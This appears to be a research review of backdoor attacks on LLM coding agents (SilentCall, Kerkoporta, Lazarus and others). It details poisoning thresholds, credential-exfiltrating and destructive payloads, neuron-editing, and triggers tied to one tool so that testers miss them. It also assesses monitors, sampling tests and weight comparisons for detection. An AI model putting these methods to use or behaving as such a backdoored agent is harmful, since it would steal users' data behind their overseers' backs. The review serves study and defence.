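The results in *Sleeper Cell* do not support adding this second stage, reinforcement learning. Averaged over 21 levels of randomness, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of triggered tests after supervised fine-tuning and in 99.6% after reinforcement learning. The researchers had set aside 100 test samples, but the percentages fit about 89 scored cases at each level, so the difference in success at greedy decoding was two cases. Neither model mentioned the upload at greedy decoding. Across all levels, nearly 1,900 tests per model, about four replies revealed the attack without reinforcement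 learning and about three with it. Pallakonda and colleagues called the second result "statistically superior stealth", but a difference of about one reply is too small to justify that claim.

*SilentCall* corrects the earlier paper with a larger test. The researchers again added reinforcement learning, in two variants, and lowered the reward if a reply mentioned the upload. At greedy decoding, supervised fine-tuning had already stopped the replies from mentioning it, and reinforcement learning changed attack success by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning did reduce false triggers when the model's output was more random. With one variant, the 4-billion-parameter model's false triggers fell from 1.28% to 0.66% at a fairly high randomness setting. This helps an attacker a little, because one of the paper's detection methods depends on those false triggers.

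The correction also makes the attack more accessible, since hobbyists and companies already use supervised fine-tuning to adapt models. The fine-tuning took about half an hour on four data-centre graphics processors, while the reinforcement learning stage took one and a half to three hours on five.

### Whether the reasoning gives the call away

Both Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they act. A harness may hide this text from the user, but an operator can usually log it when running an open-weight model. If the reasoning mentioned the upload, a simple search of the logs might reveal the theft.

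Neither paper settles whether the agent's reasoning mentions the malicious call. In *SilentCall*, the 0% figure covers only the reply to the user, and Pallakonda and colleagues report no separate measurement of the reasoning. In *Sleeper Cell*, the reward discouraged tell-tale words in the reasoning, and the conclusion states that the model conceals its actions there. However, the reported results are for "text responses" and do not separate the reasoning from the reply.

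No reported test of this attack has checked whether the agent's reasoning reveals the malicious call. It might, because some backdoored coding agents name their trigger in their reasoning, and the researchers recommend checking the reasoning in future tests. So far, the finding is only that the agent's replies hide the call, so operators who keep reasoning logs have a reason to search them.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

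*Malice in Agentland* found a sharp threshold for poisoning but did not establish whether the threshold depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately, training the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They considered the backdoor installed if it succeeded in at least 90% of triggered tests.

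With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor never installed, even when they made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often installed, but not always. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their random seed, yet their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The training loss, the error that developers usually watch during training, was almost identical in all four, so a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data can't use it to tell whether the backdoor has installed.

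The share of poisoned examples was a less reliable predictor of whether the backdoor installed. It installed in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a share of 35–45%. Still, it installed in none of the 18 runs below 15% and in 21 of the 24 above 55%, so Pallakonda and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is no steady trend. In this sweep, a high share often also meant a high number of poisoned examples, because the amount of benign data varied only by a factor of four.

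Stronger evidence that the number matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens:

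420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model. If the share had been what mattered, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. That range is far wider than in *SilentCall*, so this result is better evidence that adding clean data does not weaken a backdoor.

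They used text payloads and left agents to future work. The backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues found that an agent backdoor could survive that training, but their most successful attack used about half a million documents. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not estimate how many it takes to backdoor a finished agent through the public web.

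The threshold also varies between attacks. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned trajectories to make an agent leak customer data, compared with at least 750 examples in *SilentCall*. The difference may come from the triggers. Boisvert and colleagues used a whole sentence in a tool's result, while the model in *SilentCall* must detect a date from a few digits in an otherwise constant system message. The two studies also used different models, payloads and training methods, so this remains a guess.

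### What clean data does for the attacker

In *SilentCall*, the model also learned from clean data when to leave the payload out. The table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor. A backdoor counts as selective if it fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger.

| Benign examples | Backdoors installed | Selective | Median false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
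| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With very few benign examples, the model stole credentials on almost every request, whatever the date, so anyone who looked at its calls would have noticed immediately.

Pallakonda and colleagues describe the boundary as N ≤ B, where N is the number of poisoned examples and B is the number of benign ones. Within that limit, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors were selective, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. Souly and colleagues did not test the second case, because they always included one clean harmful request for every poisoned one.

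The ratio itself may not be what matters. Installing the backdoor takes at least 750 poisoned examples, so runs with few benign examples nearly always had more poisoned than clean data. The table is also consistent with a model needing around 2,000 benign examples to learn the date rule, regardless of N. Either way, someone who adds poisoned examples to another developer's large, clean dataset benefits from the clean examples, which don't prevent the backdoor from installing and make it harder to notice.

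### A monitor for tool calls

*SilentCall* also tests four ways to detect the attack. They differ mainly in what the defender must have.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call monitor | The agent's calls and conversation | Flagged every copy of one payload, with 1.73% false alarms |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Separated all six poisoned models from the benign twins |
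| Weight comparison | The original model and a benign twin trained the same way | Poisoned models had changed more |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a benign twin | Failed |

The monitor checks each call in two stages before the harness executes it. A small classifier first labels the call "safe", "warning" or "critical", which takes about 4 milliseconds. If the label is "critical", a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. A command that looks dangerous on its own, such as changing who can read a shared folder, can then pass if the user asked for it.

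The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls from their training conversations, of which 3,181 were malicious. The classifier alone flagged every malicious call but also 16.35% of legitimate ones. With Alibaba's 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the judge, the monitor still flagged every malicious call, and the false-alarm rate fell to 1.73%. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano lowered the rate to 0.67%, but the checks took almost four times as long and the operator had to send conversations to an outside company.

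A judge can also make detection worse, as when an even smaller Qwen model approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user happened to be asking about cloud credentials, so a command that handled credentials seemed relevant. In one of them, the model failed to distinguish reading the credentials on the user's machine from sending them elsewhere.

For an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day, the recommended setup would produce

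500 × 0.0173 ≈ 8.7

false alarms, or about 9 a day and 60 a week. GPT-5 nano would reduce this to about 3 a day, while the classifier alone would raise 82. Nine alarms are manageable for someone whose job is to review them, but a lone developer might soon start approving them without reading.

Before the trigger date, every alarm would be false. Afterwards, a SilentCall agent would set off an alarm on nearly every task, and even a careless operator would probably notice. A backdoor that fired only once would be easier to miss, because on that day just one alarm in ten would be real:

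1 / (1 + 8.7) ≈ 10%.

The 100% detection rate is weaker evidence than 3,181 tests would suggest, because every malicious call carried the same payload in a different conversation. The payload was also fairly blatant, since few tasks require uploading all of a machine's environment variables to unfamiliar storage. The classifier had not seen this payload in training, which is encouraging, but its training data included other examples of stolen credentials. Back-Reveal's disguised search requests would be a harder test, as would the calls in *Malice in Agentland*, where two existing guardrails missed nearly all of the attacks.

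Despite these limits, monitoring has an advantage over the other three methods because it can stop a malicious call at the moment the agent makes it. The call has to pass through the harness, which the operator controls, to do any harm. The monitor also works without access to the model's weights.

### Sampling at high temperature

Someone who has the weights can look for the backdoor before using the model by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature T, a token with score zᵢ has a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). A token that is 10,000 times less likely than another at a temperature of 1 is only 100 times less likely at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature can therefore bring out a call that the model has learned but normally doesn't make until 2026.

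At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1–4.1% of requests without the trigger. The benign twins never made the call in 12,000 trials, because their training data didn't contain the payload. A rule that flagged any model making the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials correctly classified every model in the study.

*Sleeper Cell* had recommended the same method on weaker evidence. Its false triggers occurred mostly at low temperatures, the opposite of the pattern in *SilentCall*. The highest rate was 2.2%, or about two cases, so the pattern in *Sleeper Cell* may well have been chance.

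The main weakness is that the researchers found the malicious call by searching for a string they had planted. A real tester would need a general detector, which could raise about as many false alarms as true ones. If the monitor's false-alarm rate of 1.73% also held at high temperature, 1,000 requests would produce about 17 false alarms and 21 to 41 malicious calls. The tester could still find the backdoor by reading the flagged calls and noticing that many send data to the same address. A payload that varied between tasks would be harder to recognise.

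### Comparing the weights with a benign twin

A site that hosts models could compare a new checkpoint with the original model it was built from. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the question is whether they changed more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over w of |F_suspect(w) − F_original(w)|,

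where F(w) is the share of weights in one block of the model that are no greater than w. If the two sets of weights have the same distribution, D is 0. They used the largest value found in any block.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, D was 0.0067 for the poisoned version and 0.0030 for the twin, a ratio of 2.2. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of about 1.5. The poisoned models had also trained for twice as many steps, because they had twice as much data. When the researchers compared the models after the same number of steps, the ratios fell to about 1.95 and 1.25. The 8-billion-parameter model's ratio is then below the 1.3 threshold they suggest for flagging a model.

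Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the poison from the effect of more training. The training steps shrank during each run. When the models were compared, the twin had finished its run but the poisoned model was only halfway through, so the poisoned model had taken larger steps on average. A twin trained on an equal amount of extra harmless data would be a better control. It would also show whether the method detects poison specifically or any additional behaviour.

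To build a matching twin, a defender must also know how the publisher trained the model, and a dishonest publisher can lie about that. The statistic would also be poor at detecting a backdoor made by editing a few neurons, because changing a tiny fraction of the weights in a block can shift D by at most that fraction.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activity on 500 ordinary requests. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model differed from the original 1.20 times as much as its twin did, but the ratio was only 1.04 for the 4-billion-parameter model. With one twin per size, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

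### Why alignment benchmarks fail

*Sleeper Cell* proposed a warning sign that is much easier to check. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, its backdoored model scored 57%, down from 81% for the original. The researchers suggested that training a model to deceive had made it less truthful in general, but they had no comparison model trained the same way without the backdoor to check this against.

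*SilentCall* compares the poisoned model with a benign twin. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0% on TruthfulQA, the benign twin 55.3% and the poisoned model 55.6%. Harmless fine-tuning caused the whole drop, so a hosting site that treated a drop in this score as a reason to reject a model would have rejected the benign twin too.

Three other benchmarks did no better. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the poisoned models scored higher than their twins. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the larger poisoned model scored about 8 points lower than its twin, but the gap for the smaller one was under 2 points.

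These benchmarks test the model in ordinary situations and average the results, but the backdoor changes its behaviour only under the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest a test that varies the context, the available tools and the temperature, and probes further wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. It would grade the model's tool calls and reasoning as well as its answers. They don't specify how to build it.

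## Coding agents triggered by what they read in a project

The date in *SilentCall* reaches everyone whose harness writes it into the system message. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues used a trigger that only some users would ever meet, a made-up keyword in the files of a software project. The user doesn't type it or know that it exists. The agent comes across it while listing a folder or searching some files, and its next step contains the attacker's tool call, which the harness runs. (The Kerkoporta was a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, according to one historian, someone left open on the day the city fell in 1453.)

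An attacker could deliver the keyword by adding a file to a public project that other people's agents will read. A filter that looks for prompt injections would find at most an odd word in that file. It would find even less if the trigger were the length of the input, as in MetaBackdoor, an attack on language models that Syros and colleagues mention.

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Pi. Using one company's model in another's harness takes little effort. Ollama's *Claude Code with Anthropic API compatibility* (2026) describes how to run Claude Code with any model available through Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. A guide from NVIDIA shows how to start either Claude Code or Codex CLI with a local Qwen model in a single command.

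### The training data and the payloads

The attack used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which run on ordinary hardware. The researchers fine-tuned them on trajectories of a much larger Qwen model solving about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code. In the poisoned copies of these trajectories, the keyword appears in a tool's result and the agent responds with the payload. Each poisoned copy was paired with a clean one that had the same context but no keyword, and in which the agent continues its task, to stop the models from treating any similar tool result as a trigger.

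The three payloads harmed availability, confidentiality and integrity. The availability payload destroys what the agent was working on, which ends the task, and the user would notice at once. The agent runs the other two alongside the requested work, which it then completes. Its final reply can leave out the extra call, as in *SilentCall*.

Syros and colleagues compared training data that had one poisoned example for every four clean trajectories with data that had one for every two. Each poisoned example also had a clean counterpart, so poisoned examples made up about 17% and 25% of the training data.

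### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar projects

The researchers tested each model on unseen tasks from the same collection as the training data, and on five open-source projects from outside that collection. In each project, they gave the agent a harmless request, such as summarising the project in two sentences or describing how the tests are organised. The keyword was in a file name in two of the projects and inside a file in the other three. They ran each model 20 times per project with the keyword and 20 times without it. They counted an attack as successful only if the harness executed the call and the call had the intended effect.

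| Parameters | Harm to | Familiar tasks, lower level | Familiar tasks, higher level | Unfamiliar projects, lower level | Unfamiliar projects, higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Availability | 95.3% | 95.3% | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| 4 billion | Confidentiality | 92.2% | 85.9% | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | Integrity | 85.9% | 93.7% | 44.3% | 89.7% |
| 9 billion | Availability | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
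| 9 billion | Confidentiality | 95.3% | 93.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | Integrity | 96.9% | 95.3% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Doubling the amount of poisoned data raised the backdoor's average success rate on unfamiliar projects from 33–63% to 84–95%, but made no consistent difference on familiar tasks. Testing only familiar tasks would have suggested that the lower amount was enough for the backdoor to work almost every time, when at that amount it failed in roughly half of the unfamiliar cases.

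Many published success rates come from the easier kind of test. *SilentCall*, for example, reports 99% on new conversations that the researchers produced in the same way as the training data. Such a result shows that the model did more than memorize its training examples, but it may overstate how often the attack would work on a stranger's computer.

The gap also matters to defenders, because the averages hide large differences between projects. At the lower level, the 4-billion-parameter model with the availability payload attacked in all 20 runs on one project and in none of the 20 on another. The models with the other two payloads never attacked in that other project either. Even a tester who knew the keyword could have tried it there 60 times, 20 with each model, and wrongly concluded that none of the three had a backdoor.

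These success rates leave out runs in which the agent never came across the keyword. The 4-billion-parameter model, whose success rate was 94.8%, saw the keyword in 90 of 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85. An attacker who plants a keyword has to allow for the agent never seeing it, and for the agent seeing it without carrying out the attack.

The experiment also doesn't show why more poison helped. The higher level both doubled the number of poisoned examples and raised their share, so either change could be responsible.

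Eleven of the twelve models never produced the payload without the keyword. The exception was the 9-billion-parameter model with the integrity payload at the higher level, which produced it in 5 of 20 clean runs on one project. Each model had only 100 clean runs, so one that produces the payload 3% of the time without the keyword would have about a 5% chance of showing no false triggers.

### Coding scores before and after

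Fine-tuning on the poisoned mixture made the models worse at coding. Syros and colleagues then trained them briefly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on ordinary coding tasks. They measured coding ability on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from Python projects. The table shows results for the models with the confidentiality payload at the higher poisoning level.

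| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

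After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite and regained more than half of its loss on SWE-bench Verified. The larger model barely recovered on either. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning restores "most or all" of the loss holds for the larger model only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. Without those runs, it scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2%.

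Excluding runs that timed out can raise the average without any improvement in the model, because hard tasks are more likely to run out of time. Fine-tuning had doubled the larger model's timeouts on SWE-bench Verified from 46 to 92, probably because the model had learned from its teacher to reason at length. Users would notice that the agent was slower, though patient ones might not mind.

The smaller model beat the original, but the original had no extra reinforcement learning. In *Tmax*, the source of many of the coding tasks, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning alone and raised its TerminalBench-Lite score from 33.6% to 54.3%. Their training was far longer and their test setup was different, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But an honest developer who put the same effort into a clean model might well have produced a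 better one.

Lower scores would also have been poor evidence of tampering, because fine-tuning on clean data can lower them too. When Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on their own clean trajectories, its TerminalBench-Lite score fell from 41.9% to 35.5%. The backdoored 9-billion-parameter model in *Kerkoporta* fell by a similar amount, from 40.9% to 35.8%. Syros and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the clean trajectories alone, so their results cannot show how much of their models' loss came from the poison.

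High benchmark scores don't show that an agent is safe, because the benchmark tasks don't contain the trigger. Training can raise the scores and leave the backdoor intact, as happened here with the smaller model. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) reports that a backdoor that makes a shopping agent buy the most expensive item even made the agent more robust.

### Why reinforcement learning left the backdoor in place

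In GRPO, attempt g at a task, with reward r₍g₎, receives the weight

A₍g₎ = (r₍g₎ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a negative weight less likely. But if the tasks never contain the keyword, the agent almost never makes a malicious attempt that training could penalise. The probability that it produces the payload after the keyword can then change only as a side effect of other updates to the model's parameters.

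There is some evidence that such side effects are small. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught models new tasks with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning and then tested their older skills. Reinforcement learning left the older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

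KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)].

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the average is over answers y that the original model gives to new tasks x. Reinforcement learning keeps this distance small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model towards answers that may be far from its own. Shenfeld and colleagues tested ordinary skills such as general knowledge and programming. If a backdoor behaves like any other learned skill, their result suggests that clean supervised fine-tuning should weaken it more than clean reinforcement learning does.

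Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents that makes them leak credentials when a certain comment appears in code they read. To simulate an honest developer's training, they then fine-tuned the models on successful coding trajectories and applied GRPO on 1,600 ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the models produced the malicious call.

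| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoored behavior, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model took the harmful action in 6% of trials before reinforcement learning and 12% after. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the increase may be due to chance.

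The drop during supervised fine-tuning is much larger than in *Malice in Agentland*, where the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. The choice of clean data may explain the difference. Zhan and colleagues took their clean data from the same collection of coding tasks as the backdoor's training data, while Boisvert and colleagues used mostly general tool-use examples to adapt a retail agent to airline work.

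A backdoor that succeeds 7–20% of the time is still dangerous in an agent that often meets the trigger. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares for clean training can achieve a much higher success rate. With a strengthened backdoor, the 7-billion-parameter model still made the malicious call in 76% of trials after both stages.

Their 30-billion-parameter model would have attracted few users, however, because planting the backdoor cut the share of tasks it solved in a smaller version of SWE-bench from 33.7% to 6.7%. The models in *Kerkoporta* lost far less performance, which makes them a more realistic threat despite their size.

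### From one harness to another

Syros and colleagues trained their models on trajectories from Claude Code. To test whether the backdoor would still work if a victim used another harness, they ran the models from the higher poisoning level in Pi and Codex CLI without further training. They used the same five unfamiliar projects.

| Parameters | Claude Code | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
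| 9 billion | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The backdoor worked in all three harnesses, but less often in those whose tools differed more from Claude Code's. Pi's shell command tool closely resembles Claude Code's. Codex CLI's has a different name and expects the command in a different form, so the model has to write the payload in a format it wasn't trained to use. When the model did produce the payload, the command was nearly always accurate, which suggests that the difficulty was in starting the call.

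Syros and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they changed the whole harness at once, including its standing instructions. Raschka observes in *Using Local Coding Agents* that developers usually optimise a model for one harness, so small Qwen models may do worse in Codex CLI on any task. Measuring the models' success on harmless tasks in each harness would show whether the backdoor weakened more than their general performance.

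Results again varied by project. On one, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack succeeded in every run in Claude Code but never in Pi or Codex CLI. On another, the 9-billion-parameter model's attack succeeded in every run in all three harnesses. A test that finds no attack in one harness or on one project is therefore weak evidence about other harnesses or projects.

### A backdoor tied to one tool

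Syros and colleagues also built a version that responds to the keyword only when the harness offers a particular tool. They chose CronList, which belongs to Claude Code's scheduling features. According to Anthropic's documentation, these let users set reminders and list or cancel scheduled tasks. The agent doesn't have to use the tool, because its description is part of the context from the start. If k is the keyword, c the context and T the set of tools on offer, the condition for the payload is

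k ∈ c and CronList ∈ T.

The training data included examples with only one of the two conditions, in which the agent behaved normally.

| Setting, with the keyword present | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with CronList | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Code without CronList | 0% | 0% |
| Pi | 0% | 0% |

An attacker could use this to target the users of one product and avoid detection everywhere else. A security team that tested the model in Pi would see nothing unusual, even if it used the right keyword. Testers could also miss the backdoor in Claude Code itself. Syros and colleagues reduced its roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep their tests light and comparable, and a tester who did the same could accidentally switch the backdoor off. Matsuoka warns that a model's behaviour in one setting cannot certify it for another, and this applies even to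 two configurations of the same program.

Even without the keyword, the 9-billion-parameter model produced the payload in 5% of runs with CronList, 1% without CronList and 2% in Pi. The zeros in the table therefore mean that the payload was rare in those settings, not that it never appeared.

An operator who removes tools the agent doesn't need might disable this kind of backdoor by luck. But the operator can't know which tool the backdoor depends on, and an attacker could choose one that every user of the harness needs.

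### What the reasoning gives away

Like the Qwen3 models in *SilentCall*, Qwen3.5 models reason in writing before they act. In the poisoned examples, this reasoning acknowledged the trigger before the malicious call and acknowledged the payload after it. To see whether these passages mattered, Syros and colleagues trained the models again without them, using the confidentiality payload at the higher poisoning level.

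| Training examples | 4 billion, familiar tasks | 4 billion, unfamiliar projects | 9 billion, familiar tasks | 9 billion, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With acknowledgement | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Without acknowledgement | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0% |

Without the acknowledgement, the attack practically stopped working on unfamiliar projects, possibly because the acknowledgement divides a hard step into two easier ones. The model first has to notice the keyword in a long tool result and write that it has done so. It can then base the malicious call on the sentence it just wrote, which looks much the same in every project. Without that sentence, the model has to connect the keyword to the call in one step, and it may instead rely on other features of the training examples that a new project doesn't share.

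This helps a defender who can read the reasoning. The first acknowledgement comes before the call, so a harness could check the reasoning and hold the call until someone has reviewed it. The user would not need to know the trigger in advance, because the reasoning would identify it. Reading only the final reply would not provide this warning.

How much this helps depends on how often a successful attack comes with reasoning that reveals it. Let x be the context, r the reasoning and m the malicious call. Then

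P(m | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(m | x, r),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. A perfect reader catches only the part of this sum in which r mentions the trigger or the call. Syros and colleagues' comparison shows that the acknowledgements mattered in training, but it doesn't measure how large that part is once the model is in use. A real monitor would also have to recognise an acknowledgement in whatever words the attacker had chosen, and a plausible excuse for the call would be harder to spot than an open mention of a trigger.

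Syros and colleagues don't expect the weakness to last. They cite work by their co-author Giorgio Severi and others in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's chosen output while its written reasoning looked harmless. They suggest that similar training might hide a coding agent's backdoor too.

They also suspect that larger models may be able to learn the connection between trigger and payload directly, without the acknowledgement. When it was left out, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack failed everywhere, but the 9-billion-parameter model's still succeeded in 60.9% of familiar tasks, which they attribute to its greater capacity. So far this is a guess based on two model sizes and one payload, and on unfamiliar projects the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

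Research on reasoning in general gives the guess some support. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning and that more capable ones tend to be harder to monitor. In its own experiments, however, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the larger models followed their written steps more consistently when a problem had more steps than a model could work through internally. Recognising a keyword and producing a fixed command takes very few steps, so a large model can probably do it without writing anything down.

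## A backdoor made by editing a few neurons

The agent backdoors described so far all came from training on poisoned data, but anyone who can write to a finished model's checkpoint file can also change its weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) introduced Lazarus, a method that backdoors an agent by editing only six or seven neurons in a model with billions of weights. The researchers work at Microsoft, and some of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

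Editing weights to plant a behaviour predates Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues mention a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to a public repository. The model's benchmark scores stayed normal. Lazarus instead makes the model write a command, which a harness then executes.

### Neurons the model can spare

A neuron in a language model responds to a pattern in the model's internal state and adds to that state. In the last block before the output, this addition makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons in that block, many of which have little effect on ordinary input.

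Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching the group off barely changes the model's predictions. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used to study forgetting. In Nemotron and in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, they could switch off 128 neurons at once and keep the average divergence κ below 0.001. A standard inequality then limits how much probability moves between tokens on average:

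shift ≤ √(κ / 2) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.022,

or about two percentage points. A backdoor needs far fewer than 128 neurons.

Lazarus makes each chosen neuron promote one token of the attacker's command. The first neuron activates on the trigger, and each later one activates on the trigger together with the tokens already written, so the model writes the command one token at a time. The neurons barely activate on other input. A seven-token command takes about seven neurons.

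Seven tokens can be enough to do a lot of harm, because a short command can download and run a script of any length, as in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues.

The researchers first calculated the edit directly, but for the main results they also briefly trained the edited neurons, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The abstract's claim that the method works "without model training" is therefore slightly overstated. In one Nemotron test, the added training cut the divergence from the clean model on ordinary input from 2.8 to 0.002.

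### What six or seven neurons achieved

In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. The table shows results for triggers that appear while the agent is working, in a tool's output or in the agent's own text.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training trajectories | Attack success | False triggers | KL divergence on ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
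| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

Only 7 of the 23 trajectories contained the trigger. The attack also used data beyond these 23. Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the neurons using the full training set, which for Nemotron included about 1,600 clean examples, and they used a separate validation set to pick the best of 18 settings.

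Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor reliably. With the full training data, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on validation examples from the same tasks. The final test added new tasks and standing instructions and a harness not used in training, and success fell to 83.7%. *Kerkoporta* found a similar gap between familiar tasks and unfamiliar projects. The method also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B-it.

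The false-trigger rates of zero should give an attacker only limited reassurance, because the test used is a weak one for false triggers. The researchers ran each edited model over recorded text and checked which token it gave the highest probability at every point. This is a reasonable way to test whether the payload follows the trigger. But if the first neuron misfires on ordinary input, the recorded text continues with its own next word instead of the payload's first token. The second neuron then has nothing to react to, so the complete payload is very unlikely to appear.

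An appendix reports a better test, in which Nemotron wrote its own responses and received real tool output. The payload appeared in 98.9% of trials when the trigger was in the user's request and in 98.7% when the trigger appeared during the task. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in none of the 2,104 trials of the first kind and in about three (0.14%) of the 2,169 trials of the second. Both tests count how often the model outputs the command, so neither measures completed harm.

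The edits did little visible damage. On Terminal-Bench, the clean Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions solved 37 each. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The triggers were strings such as "yml" and "django", which appeared in about half of the agents' tasks. This made them convenient for an experiment, but a tester would have met one almost immediately. The paper's opening example, an agent that turns malicious when it sees a certain date, is only an illustration. Zeng and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict better than chance which tasks would later contain the trigger. The edited neurons may therefore have relied partly on the kind of task, and a rare word that could appear in any task might be harder for them to detect.

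### The same command in another harness

A payload written in one harness's tool-call format may fail in another, so Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B on examples in 15 formats. The payload was a command that deletes a decoy folder, and the model had to predict the whole call exactly, including the punctuation around the command.

| Harness | In the training data | Exact calls |
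|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 74.8% |
| terminus-2 | Yes | 26.2% |
| swe-agent | No | 40.0% |

The model scored 40% on an unseen format (22 of 55 trials), which shows that it had learned something more general than a fixed string from the edit, though it scored lower on one of the formats it had seen. In 88 of the 96 failures in terminus-2, every token of the command was correct and the errors were in the surrounding brackets, separators or other fields.

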